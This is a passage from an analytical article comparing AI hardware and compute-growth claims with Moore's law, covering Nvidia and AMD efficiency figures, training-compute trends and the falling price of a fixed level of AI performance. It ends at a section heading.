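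Multi-token prediction makes a larger difference at high speeds. The model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so it reads its weights once for all of them. Patel and colleagues found that this cut the cost per million tokens from $2.35 to $0.11, a factor of 21, for a GB300 rack delivering 150 tokens per second to each user, and by a factor of 4.4 in another configuration. Each comparison used the same hardware with and without multi-token prediction, and the accuracy of the answers hardly changed.

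New systems also improve quickly in their first year. Eassa reports that better Nvidia software made the GB200 up to five times as fast on low-latency work within four months. In the March keynote, Huang showed companies' average speeds rising from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000 after a software update on the same machines. By contrast, the H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100, gained nothing in four months of InferenceX tests with Nvidia's software, because it was already near its theoretical limit. So software can account for much of the apparent progress soon after a launch, but the gains run out as programmers learn to use the hardware fully.

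### MLPerf's smaller ratios

MLPerf tests the same DeepSeek model under fixed rules. In the offline scenario, the system gets all requests at once and no user is waiting. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system must answer within set limits. Nvidia published these per-GPU results for the September 2025 round.

| System | Offline (tokens per second per GPU) | Server (tokens per second per GPU) |
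|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1,253 | 556 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 4,024 | 2,327 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 5,842 | 2,907 |

The GB300 was 4.7 times as fast as the H200 offline and 5.2 times as fast in the server scenario. MLCommons, the organization that runs MLPerf, did not verify the Hopper results. If a GB300 GPU uses about twice as much power as an H200, including its share of the rest of the system, the gains per watt are 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold. Both are larger than the 1.5-fold gain Huang ascribed to Moore's law but far smaller than 35-fold.

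In the server test of the April 2026 round, the cloud company Nebius got up to 2.7 times as many tokens from the same GB300 hardware as Nvidia had six months earlier. If the H200 has not also improved, the GB300's lead per GPU is now about 14-fold. The round also added an interactive DeepSeek test with a minimum speed five times that of the server test, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. This should make MLPerf more informative about fast services, although The Decoder warns that companies' submissions differ too much for simple comparisons.

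Rubin debuted in the next round, v6.1, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The page lists 1,183,327 tokens per second for 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300 GPUs, which makes Rubin 1.75 times as fast per GPU. The GB300 system may lose some efficiency coordinating four racks, so Rubin's lead could be smaller in a comparison of single racks.

### Rubin and the year-old baseline

The first published Rubin measurements came from CoreWeave, a cloud company, in July 2026. At 150 tokens per second per user, its Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. But the GB200 figures dated from 2025 and didn't include the following year of software improvements. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with their own newer Blackwell results.

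| Tokens per second per user | Output per megawatt, against GB200 with 2025 software | Output per megawatt, against GB300 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | under 3 at low speeds | about 2 |
| 150 | about 10 | between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | about 6 | about 4 |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4 |

The 5.4 figure reflects the same effect as the worked example. Ibarra and colleagues explain that 300 tokens per second is the last, barely usable point on the GB300's curve. Only Rubin works at 350 tokens per second.

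Rubin's cost advantage is smaller because each GPU-hour costs an operator an estimated $3.57, compared with $2.36 for the GB300 and $1.84 for the GB200. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second, tokens from a GB200 with current software cost about 1.5 times as much as tokens from Rubin.

The older baseline allows a fair comparison of the two launches, because Rubin's software is also new and should improve. But a customer choosing between racks in July 2026 could buy a Blackwell system with the better software. CoreWeave's data came from a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified it.

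A month later, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claimed a much larger gain. Nvidia used DeepSeek V4 Pro and AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark, to replay recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. These sessions can include hundreds of thousands of input tokens, which makes memory and links more important. Rubin produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as the GB300, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result.

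Nvidia put the GB300's lead over Hopper at up to 15-fold on the same workload. In AgentPerf, a benchmark from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, Nvidia reports that the GB300 could run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt. Both figures are well below the 50 that Huang quoted in March, although the workloads are closer to what customers now do. The 15-fold and 30-fold figures can't be multiplied to show that Rubin is 450 times as efficient as Hopper, because each is a maximum and the two may occur at different speeds.

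### Turning tokens into revenue

Huang used these curves to estimate how much money a data center could earn. His chart implied annual revenue of about $30 billion from a gigawatt of Blackwell GPUs and $150 billion from a gigawatt of Rubin, according to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026). Glenn Lockwood, who writes about high-performance computing, argues that such charts appeal mainly to investors and leave out most of what determines whether buying the GPUs pays off.

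The largest omission is the cost of building the data center. Lockwood estimates this at about $10 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, based on Microsoft's spending on one site. That is probably too low, because Huang said in the keynote that an empty one-gigawatt facility costs about $40 billion, spread over 15 years. Lockwood estimates that electricity adds about $850 million a year.

The chart also assumes that every GPU is busy all year. Lockwood considers this unrealistic and cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing time fell by 70 to 80 percent within two years, which makes delays in getting a system running expensive. Lockwood's example of such a delay is that Microsoft had its first GB200 rack running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained on that hardware until December 2025 at the earliest. This example is weaker than the others, because a provider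 can use new GPUs to serve existing models while it trains the next one.

The arithmetic also multiplies a larger supply of tokens by a fixed price, but competition should bring the price down if every provider buys Rubin. The projections have already dropped sharply. By Lockwood's reading of the 2025 chart, one megawatt of GB200 GPUs could earn more than $2.5 billion a year, or more than $2.5 trillion per gigawatt. The 2026 chart shows the same generation earning about one-eightieth as much.

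Lockwood nevertheless accepts much of Nvidia's approach. Power is a better basis for comparison than rack space because it limits how much equipment a data center can run, and tokens per second are closer to what customers buy than FLOP/s. Lockwood also approves of showing the whole trade-off between output and speed, and expects buyers to get better value from Rubin than from Blackwell. But for inference, Lockwood would pay more attention to tokens per year than per second, because a fast system that often breaks down may produce less than a slower, more reliable one.

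### AMD's efficiency goals

AMD has set public targets for energy efficiency that don't depend on a chosen speed per user. The first was a 30-fold gain between 2020 and 2025 for a server with four accelerators and a host processor. AMD measured efficiency as the server's matrix multiplication speed divided by its rated power, using 64-bit arithmetic for scientific computing and lower precision for AI training. In 2025 AMD announced a 38-fold gain.

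AMD's next goal is a 20-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2024 to 2030, this time for a whole rack. The new formula combines sustained arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the bandwidth of the links between GPUs into a weighted index, then divides by the rack's power. Training and inference count equally. AMD also assumes that models will continue to move to narrower number formats, so part of the planned gain depends on formats that have little room left to narrow.

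The first goal required efficiency to double about once a year, and the newer one requires it to double every 17 months. Over two years, roughly one generation of chips, the newer goal amounts to a 2.7-fold gain per watt.

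## Claims that count more chips as progress

AMD's goals are for output per watt, which, unlike total computing power, doesn't rise when a customer buys more hardware. Nvidia's largest claim about total computing power came in a video in Huang's March 2026 keynote, which promised "40 million times more compute in just ten years". That is a doubling every 4.8 months, and more than half of the doublings probably come from adding GPUs.

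### Where 40 million comes from

The video begins with the DGX-1 of April 2016, a server with eight Pascal GPUs and a speed of 170 teraflops (trillion operations per second). It ends with Vera Rubin, whose rack of 72 GPUs reaches 3.6 exaflops, or 3.6 million teraflops, according to Nvidia's transcript. The ratio between the two is

3,600,000 / 170 = about 21,000,

which is roughly 1,900 times too small.

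Even the 21,000 figure compares speeds in different number formats. The DGX-1's 170 teraflops is its peak in FP16, as TechSpot notes. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists the rack's 3.6 exaflops as its peak in NVFP4, and that figure also includes the speedup from sparsity. Correcting for the number of bits lowers the ratio to about 5,300, and then removing sparsity lowers it to 3,700. In dense FP16 on both machines, the rack is 1,700 times as fast.

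Nvidia didn't explain the missing factor of 1,900 in the keynote, and Mujtaba repeats the 40 million without showing how it was calculated. Nvidia most likely counted more racks. Just before the claim, the narration describes "seven chips, five rack-scale computers, one revolutionary AI supercomputer". Nvidia uses nearly the same words for the Vera Rubin POD, a group of 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs that runs at 60 exaflops. But one POD is only about 350,000 times as fast as a DGX-1, so reaching 40 million would take 113 PODs.

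About 1,900 Rubin racks, containing 136,000 GPUs, could supply the compute of 40 million DGX-1s without other hardware. That is a realistic size for a leading AI company's data center. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs of the previous generation, as Duprey reported in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”* (2026). In dense 8-bit arithmetic, 136,000 Rubin GPUs equal about 1.2 million H100s, while the largest AI data center known to Epoch AI equals 1.5 million. Nvidia seems to have compared a single server from 2016 with one of the largest data centers of 2026.

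On that assumption, the claim has four parts.

| Source of the gain | From | To | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed per GPU | 21 teraflops | 4,000 teraflops | 188 | 7.6 |
| 4-bit numbers and sparsity | 4,000 teraflops | 50,000 teraflops | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| GPUs per server or rack | 8 | 72 | 9 | 3.2 |
| Number of racks (inferred) | 1 | about 1,900 | about 1,900 | 10.9 |

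The last two rows together account for a 17,000-fold increase in the number of GPUs. Eight P100s cost about $40,000 at the launch price that The Next Platform gave. At the $35,000 it expected for a Blackwell GPU, 136,000 GPUs would cost $4.8 billion, and Rubin GPUs probably cost more. So spending increases more than 100,000-fold in this comparison.

Even with enough money, nobody in 2016 could have trained one model efficiently on 17,000 DGX-1s, because the links and software for it didn't exist. Some of the growth in the number of GPUs therefore reflects engineering progress. But "compute" covers both the engineering and the budget, and readers can easily attribute the whole gain to the product. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote*, for example, reports the 40 million as the claimed performance of the Vera Rubin platform, which it calls a "rack-scale supercomputer".

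Huang has also given a much lower figure for the gain over a decade. The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years* quotes him as putting it at 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold and adding that with numbers so big "it really doesn't matter". By Nvidia's peak figures, it would take between 5 and 47 Rubin racks to reach that multiple of one DGX-1's performance.

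### OpenAI's 3.4 months

Comparisons between total compute and Moore's law became popular in May 2018, two months after Huang announced his law. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That compute grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Doubling every two years, the Moore's law rate, would have given a 7-fold increase.

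AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's original text, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law. At that rate, Moore's law would have produced a 12-fold increase. Most of the later change in the comparison came from OpenAI's choice of a slower rate for Moore's law.

The analysis estimated the operations that each training run actually performed, rather than the hardware's peak speed. Where possible, OpenAI counted the operations a model needs for one example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it used the hardware. For AlexNet, this gave

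2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflops × 5.5 days × 0.33 = 0.0057 petaflop/s-days,

where 0.33 is the assumed share of peak speed that the GPUs achieved. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Counting the operations directly gave 0.0054, so the methods agreed well. OpenAI counted every operation equally regardless of precision, which means that a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers would show up as growth.

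OpenAI attributed the trend mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It credited custom hardware with part of the growth. From 2012 to 2014, most of the training runs in the analysis used one to eight GPUs rated at 1 to 2 teraflops each. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs rated at 5 to 10 teraflops each. Individual chips had become about five times as fast, while the number used in a run had grown more than tenfold.

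OpenAI also estimated that the largest training runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, compared with a world hardware budget of $1 trillion a year, and concluded that absolute limits on this growth "remain far away". Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and questioned whether it could continue. A short calculation supports his doubt. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. If chip performance per dollar rose 1.41-fold a year, spending would have had to grow 8.2-fold a year. At that rate, the hardware cost of a single training run would have risen from $5 million to $1 trillion in less than six years, by early 2024.

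### What later estimates found

Growth slowed almost immediately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown more than 400-fold in just two and a half years.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) explained both results with a much larger set of 123 systems. In this data, the compute used to train most systems doubled about every six months from 2010. In late 2015, large companies began training a few models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time, and compute for this group doubled only about every ten months. OpenAI had fitted one line through 15 systems from both groups, so it counted the jump between them as steady growth. Lyzhov, who added seven later systems, measured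 growth after the jump and found that it had nearly stopped.

| Source | Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, later addition | early AI systems | 1959 to 2012 | about 2 years |
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | largest systems | 2018 to 2020 | over 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 systems | 1952 to 2010 | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 ordinary systems | 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
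| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large systems | late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | leading language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months |

The estimate for large systems is uncertain, ranging from 8 to 17 months, and Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the two groups are distinct. Still, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time now looks like another rate inflated by a one-time jump over a short period. But training compute has kept growing far faster than Moore's law, at 5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard.

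### Nadella's six months

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has repeatedly said that AI doubles every six months, but he has described what doubles in different ways. In his *Microsoft Build 2024* keynote in May, he said "these things" double, referring to scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it. In his *AI Tour Keynote* (2024), given in Berlin that October, he first said "performance" doubles, then "tokens or performance per dollar per watt".

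The best-known version is from November 2024, when Nadella said that Moore's law had meant "doubling in performance every 18 months" and that "with AI, we've now started to see that doubling every six months or so" (transcript, *Ignite KEY01*, 2024). He gave no metric or data. In his *Bangalore AI Tour Keynote* (2025), he said that "capacity" was doubling.

Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* reported the November remark under a headline about AI capabilities doubling every six months. Nadella hadn't used the word "capabilities" for what was doubling. Under the scaling laws he cited, each doubling of training compute reduces a model's prediction errors by a small percentage, without making the model twice as good at anything.

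Nadella's figure is close to the growth rate of training compute and probably comes from it, since he linked the figure to scaling laws in 2024 and to pretraining in 2025. The figure was accurate for training compute, but performance per dollar per watt is a very different quantity, because a bigger budget doesn't raise it. In Berlin, Nadella attributed the doubling to compute, scale, data and better algorithms together, so he may have meant the efficiency of whole AI systems rather than chips, but he gave no measurement of that either.

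Microsoft's growth shows how quickly a company can raise its total computing power by buying more chips. At Build, Nadella said that in six months the company had added 30 times the computing power of the supercomputer it had announced the previous November, an increase too large to come from better chips alone.

### Better chips and bigger budgets

Epoch AI's current figures make it possible to separate spending from technology. Its dashboard lists 5-fold annual growth in the compute used to train leading language models and 3.5-fold growth in the cost of training. Dividing one by the other gives the growth in compute per dollar:

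5 / 3.5 = 1.43 a year,

or a doubling every 23 months. Without the growth in budgets, training compute would therefore have grown at almost exactly the pace of Moore's law.

The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and doubles every nine months. Here Epoch AI supplies the growth in performance per dollar, 1.49-fold a year, so the division gives the growth in spending:

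2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68 a year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | From spending | From performance per dollar | Share of doublings from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading models | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.43 | 78% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 | 1.68 | 1.49 | 56% |

Spending on the largest training runs has grown much faster than spending on chips as a whole. The factor of 3.5 also reflects longer training runs, because using the same chips for twice as many days costs about twice as much.

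The split for chip sales is approximate because the two rates cover different periods. The 2.5-fold rate applies to the period since 2024, while the 1.49-fold rate averages the slow gains of 2023 with the fast ones after the switch to Blackwell. In 2023, the computing power sold grew about 6-fold a year, almost entirely because buyers spent more. In 2025, better value for money probably contributed more than larger budgets.

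In the March keynote, Huang said he believed that demand for computing had risen a millionfold in two years, because each task needed 10,000 times as much compute and people used AI 100 times as much. He called the million "the feeling that we all have". At Epoch AI's rate, the computing power sold per quarter grew about 6-fold in two years, so the million can't describe compute that anyone received.

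### Does it matter where the compute comes from?

Moore's law includes a condition on cost. A customer who orders twice as many chips gets twice the compute, but the chips are no better or cheaper. In OpenAI's historical data, training compute doubled about every two years before 2012, in line with Moore's law. It then grew faster than better chips alone could have made possible, which OpenAI attributed partly to a greater willingness to spend on large experiments.

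The best argument for counting total compute is that a model's abilities depend on how much compute its developers used, whether it came from better chips or a larger budget. OpenAI chose compute per model for this reason, arguing that it was more likely than the speed of a single GPU to track how powerful the best models are. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, makes a similar case in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, complaining that skeptics point to the slowing of Moore's law and overlook the "combined forces" behind the growth in compute.

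Counting more chips as progress is the right approach for predicting what AI can do. A forecast made in 2018 from chip speeds alone would have badly underestimated the models of 2026, and Epoch AI considers scale the main driver of AI progress. But even total training compute is an incomplete guide, because it leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to work through a problem in text before answering. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

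The source of the compute matters a great deal for predicting how long the growth can last. If training budgets stopped growing but compute per dollar kept improving at its recent pace, the doubling time for training compute would rise from 5 months to 23. Epoch AI expects the current trends to continue through 2030. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a run that cost $1 billion at the end of 2026 would be matched by one costing $150 billion four years later.

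## The falling price of a fixed level of AI performance

The cost of training a leading model grows about 3.5-fold each year, but the price of matching an older model's performance has fallen even faster. The best-known figure comes from Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, in which he wrote that the price of "a given level of AI" falls tenfold every year. He cited a roughly 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, and called the trend "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law. The venture capital firm a16z had published the same rate three months earlier.

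A price that falls tenfold each year halves every 3.6 months, five times as often as under the 18-month version of Moore's law that Altman used.

### Altman's example does not fit his rate

If prices fell tenfold a year, they would fall about 22-fold in 16 months. A 150-fold fall in that time equals a fall of about 43-fold a year, so either the tenfold rate or the 150-fold example needs explaining.

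Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a 2024 newsletter article. To get a single price, Epoch AI assumes three input tokens for every output token, which gives

(3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50.

The table compares this with Epoch AI's prices for OpenAI's later models.

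| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 | Equivalent fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | 144-fold | 40-fold |
| GPT-4o, updated version | August 2024 | $4.38 | 8.6-fold | 4.6-fold |

Only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o, comes close to the 150-fold price drop Altman cited, so he almost certainly named the wrong model. The price of GPT-4o itself fell more slowly than the general rate he gave.

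GPT-4o mini is still a reasonable choice for Altman's argument, which depends on the cheaper model being as good as GPT-4. In Epoch AI's data, it at least matched GPT-4 on science questions, coding, difficult math and the preferences of human judges, but it fell short on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4 on MMLU as well as on science, coding and human preference, and it cost $0.18 in February 2025. That is a 208-fold fall in price in 23 months, or 17-fold a year, so a stricter version of Altman's example still supports a rate above tenfold.

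### How to build a fixed-performance price

A fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which some model reaches a given benchmark score. In a 2025 study of inference prices, Epoch AI chose a score, went through models in order of release, and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than any earlier model. The table shows the result for GPT-4's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology.

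| Date | Cheapest model | Score | Price per million tokens | Price on fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 | $0.08 |

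For the last column, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend, as Del Sozzo and colleagues did for GPU speeds, and found that the price fell about 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give 27-fold a year. The trend assumes a steady rate, but the price fell 288-fold in the first 14 months and only 8 percent in the next seven.

The price of a given level of performance can fall without any company cutting the price of an existing product. A customer who switched from the original GPT-4 to each new, cheaper model would have saved more than 99 percent, but would have saved nothing by staying with the original.

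### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

Epoch AI repeated the procedure for six benchmarks and several scores on each. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For models released from January 2024 on, the median was 200-fold.

The upper end of that range deserves little weight. The fastest price decline in the data is for matching GPT-4o's 53 percent on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four models released within seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, a factor of about 60. The figure of 900 comes from extrapolating that pace to a full year.

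The rate of price decline is also extremely sensitive to the chosen score. Lowering the threshold from 53 percent to GPT-4 Turbo's 50 percent moves the starting point back to November 2023 and reduces the rate from about 900-fold to 47-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA Diamond scores at around three percentage points, so measurement noise could determine which rate a researcher reports.

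The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on general knowledge and coding fell most slowly, by a factor of about nine a year. These trends cover about a year and a half, which makes them more credible as annual rates. Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

### The MIT estimate

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the same trend with more models and a better definition of price. Epoch AI had used the price per token and left out reasoning models, which use far more tokens. The MIT team included them and calculated the cost of running the whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price per token from any provider.

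The prices came from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, the team had 138 prices for 93 models. It then estimated

log(cost of benchmark) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × score + *β*₂ × time,

after transforming the scores to allow for the fact that they cannot exceed 100 percent. The coefficient *β*₂ measures how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. In its main analysis, the team left out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. The remaining models are the ones a careful buyer would consider.

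| Benchmark | Fall per year, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Fall per year, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (math) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The team summarizes these results as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The software estimate uses only 13 prices, and its interval includes a rise in costs. The rate again depended on the performance threshold, with the cost falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

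Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are much lower than Epoch AI's: they count all the tokens a model uses, they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and they leave out the unusual early years of the market. The third reason is doubtful, because Epoch AI found that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. The first two are more convincing. Epoch AI has so few models per trend that one unusually cheap model can greatly change its rate.

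### Competition, hardware and algorithms

The MIT study also estimates why prices fell. Developers publish the weights of open-weight models, so anyone can run them. Many companies therefore compete to offer these models, and none can charge much more than its costs. For this reason, the team uses the price trend for open-weight models to measure technical progress and attributes the faster fall among closed models to competition. It divides the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware and attributes the remainder to better algorithms.

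The next table applies this method to the published rates for the best-value models. It compares open-weight models with all models, rather than with closed ones, so that multiplying the factors gives the total.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total fall per year | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here includes better training data, mixture-of-experts designs, the distillation of large models into small ones, and probably some of the savings from running models in narrower number formats. If the companies that host open-weight models accepted thinner margins over time, that would also count as better algorithms.

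The hardware factor of 1.43 is based on the assumption that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30 percent a year. But Epoch AI, the source of the figure, estimated that performance per dollar rises about 30 percent a year, which would give a factor of 1.3. The choice hardly matters, because algorithms still contribute about threefold with Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49.

A bigger weakness is that the threefold gain appears only among the best-value models. For all open-weight models, the cost of GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2-fold a year before adjusting for hardware, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. The team attributes this to many developers optimizing for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed.

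Some of these causes can keep lowering prices for longer than others. If a provider charges four times its costs, competition can reduce the price fourfold, but only once. Better algorithms have no such obvious limit, although Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that models below some size are too small to be good general agents, however well developers distill them. In 2024, a16z doubted that quantization could keep lowering prices as it had.

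### Newer estimates

In that February 2026 article, Epoch AI estimated the trend at "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. It also acknowledged that its 2025 study was not ideal evidence, because the study left out reasoning models and its results were probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models trained with the benchmarks in mind.

The article's main example shows why the price per token can mislead. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost around three times as much, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

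*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026, with Emberson), a larger study published in September, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell about 47 percent per quarter from 2023 on, or 13-fold a year. Like the MIT study, this one counts the cost of completing the task. It also allows for different reasoning settings and token limits.

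The example given with the result again shows a faster decline than the average. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 family scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes this as a roughly 725-fold decline in under 18 months. That is about 80-fold a year. At the study's average rate, the cost would have fallen less than 50-fold over the same period.

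Altman's tenfold rate therefore looks about right for the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score. The top of the MIT range is close to it, and Epoch AI's latest estimate is slightly higher.

### When a cheap model is not really as good

All of these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. But a model can score higher without being more useful if its developers train it on the benchmark's own questions, even by accident, or on material chosen to resemble them. Developers of newer models have had more opportunity to do this, so it may account for part of the apparent fall in price.

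In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined scores from many benchmarks into a single capability scale and looked for benchmarks on which newer models did better than their other scores would predict. Six of the nine benchmarks the test could examine showed this pattern. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but with two of three statistical methods it cut the measured gain in capability at a given price by about half. With the third, the reduction was smaller and uncertain.

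Even without contamination, a cheap model can match an expensive one on one test and trail it on others. Phi 4, the small Microsoft model at the end of Epoch AI's 900-fold trend, equaled GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. In the same dataset, it scored below the original GPT-4 on MMLU, and human judges preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Phi 4. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A fixed-performance price is especially vulnerable to this problem because the cheapest model that reaches the required score sets the price, regardless of its other qualities.

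Epoch AI's 2025 method also picks out temporary discounts. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash launched at promotional prices, which their developers raised once many customers were using them. Epoch's method would keep the low launch prices on its list and ignore the later increases. The MIT team also removed price increases from its data, because it thought most of them came from cheap providers dropping old models.

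It is harder to tell whether providers sell below cost, since they rarely publish what a token costs them. In 2025, Epoch AI considered whether shrinking margins explained the falling prices and found no clear evidence that they did. The MIT team excluded models offered for free. If some of the remaining prices were below cost, they would overstate the progress until the subsidy ended.

### What a price index shows

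Economists faced a similar problem with computers. Manufacturers kept replacing old models with better ones at similar prices, so the price tags alone showed little of the improvement. A matched-model index compares each product only with itself from month to month, and misses any gain that arrives with a new product. A hedonic index instead estimates how price depends on quality:

log(price) = month effect + *β* × capability.

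If the month effect falls, buyers are paying less for the same capability. The index uses the whole range of models on sale, whereas a fixed-performance price uses only the cheapest model above a set performance level.

Zhu built both kinds of index from more than 21,000 list prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7 percent a year and the hedonic index about 40 percent. At 40 percent a year, the price halves every 16 months, slightly faster than the 18-month doubling in Altman's version of Moore's law. The 95 percent confidence interval for the hedonic estimate is wide, from about 10 to 59 percent a year. Half of the hedonic index's fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and small versions of GPT-5 appeared. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

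*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds a faster decline of 71 percent a year, or 3.4-fold. It covers a longer period, from February 2024 to October 2026, gives more weight to more widely used models, and adjusts for speed and for how much text a model can take in. The average price customers paid per token fell only 17 percent a year, because many spent part of the savings on better models. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) makes the related point that the 13-fold figure does not measure average prices.

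Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, groups models by market tier instead of adjusting for capability. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Du calls both rates significantly faster than the two-year version of Moore's law. But a mid-tier model of 2026 is far better than one of 2023, so these rates understate how much more buyers get for their money.

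| Source | What it measures | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three Observations* | "a given level of AI" | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | cheapest tokens at a given score | 50-fold (median) | 2.1 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Roodman | cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
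| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | hedonic index, weighted by use | 3.4-fold | under 7 months |
| Zhu | hedonic index | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

The 13-fold and 1.7-fold figures are compatible because they measure different prices. The first applies to a customer who needs only a fixed score and switches as soon as a cheaper model reaches it. The second describes the general level of list prices, including those of models that few such customers would choose. Zhu's index also measures price per token, so it misses savings from models that need fewer tokens.

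Zhu tried to measure the price of completing a task and found no clear decline. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's result because Zhu included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's data. Zhu also assumed that each model always used as many tokens as it did in mid-2026.

### A fairer comparison than Moore's law

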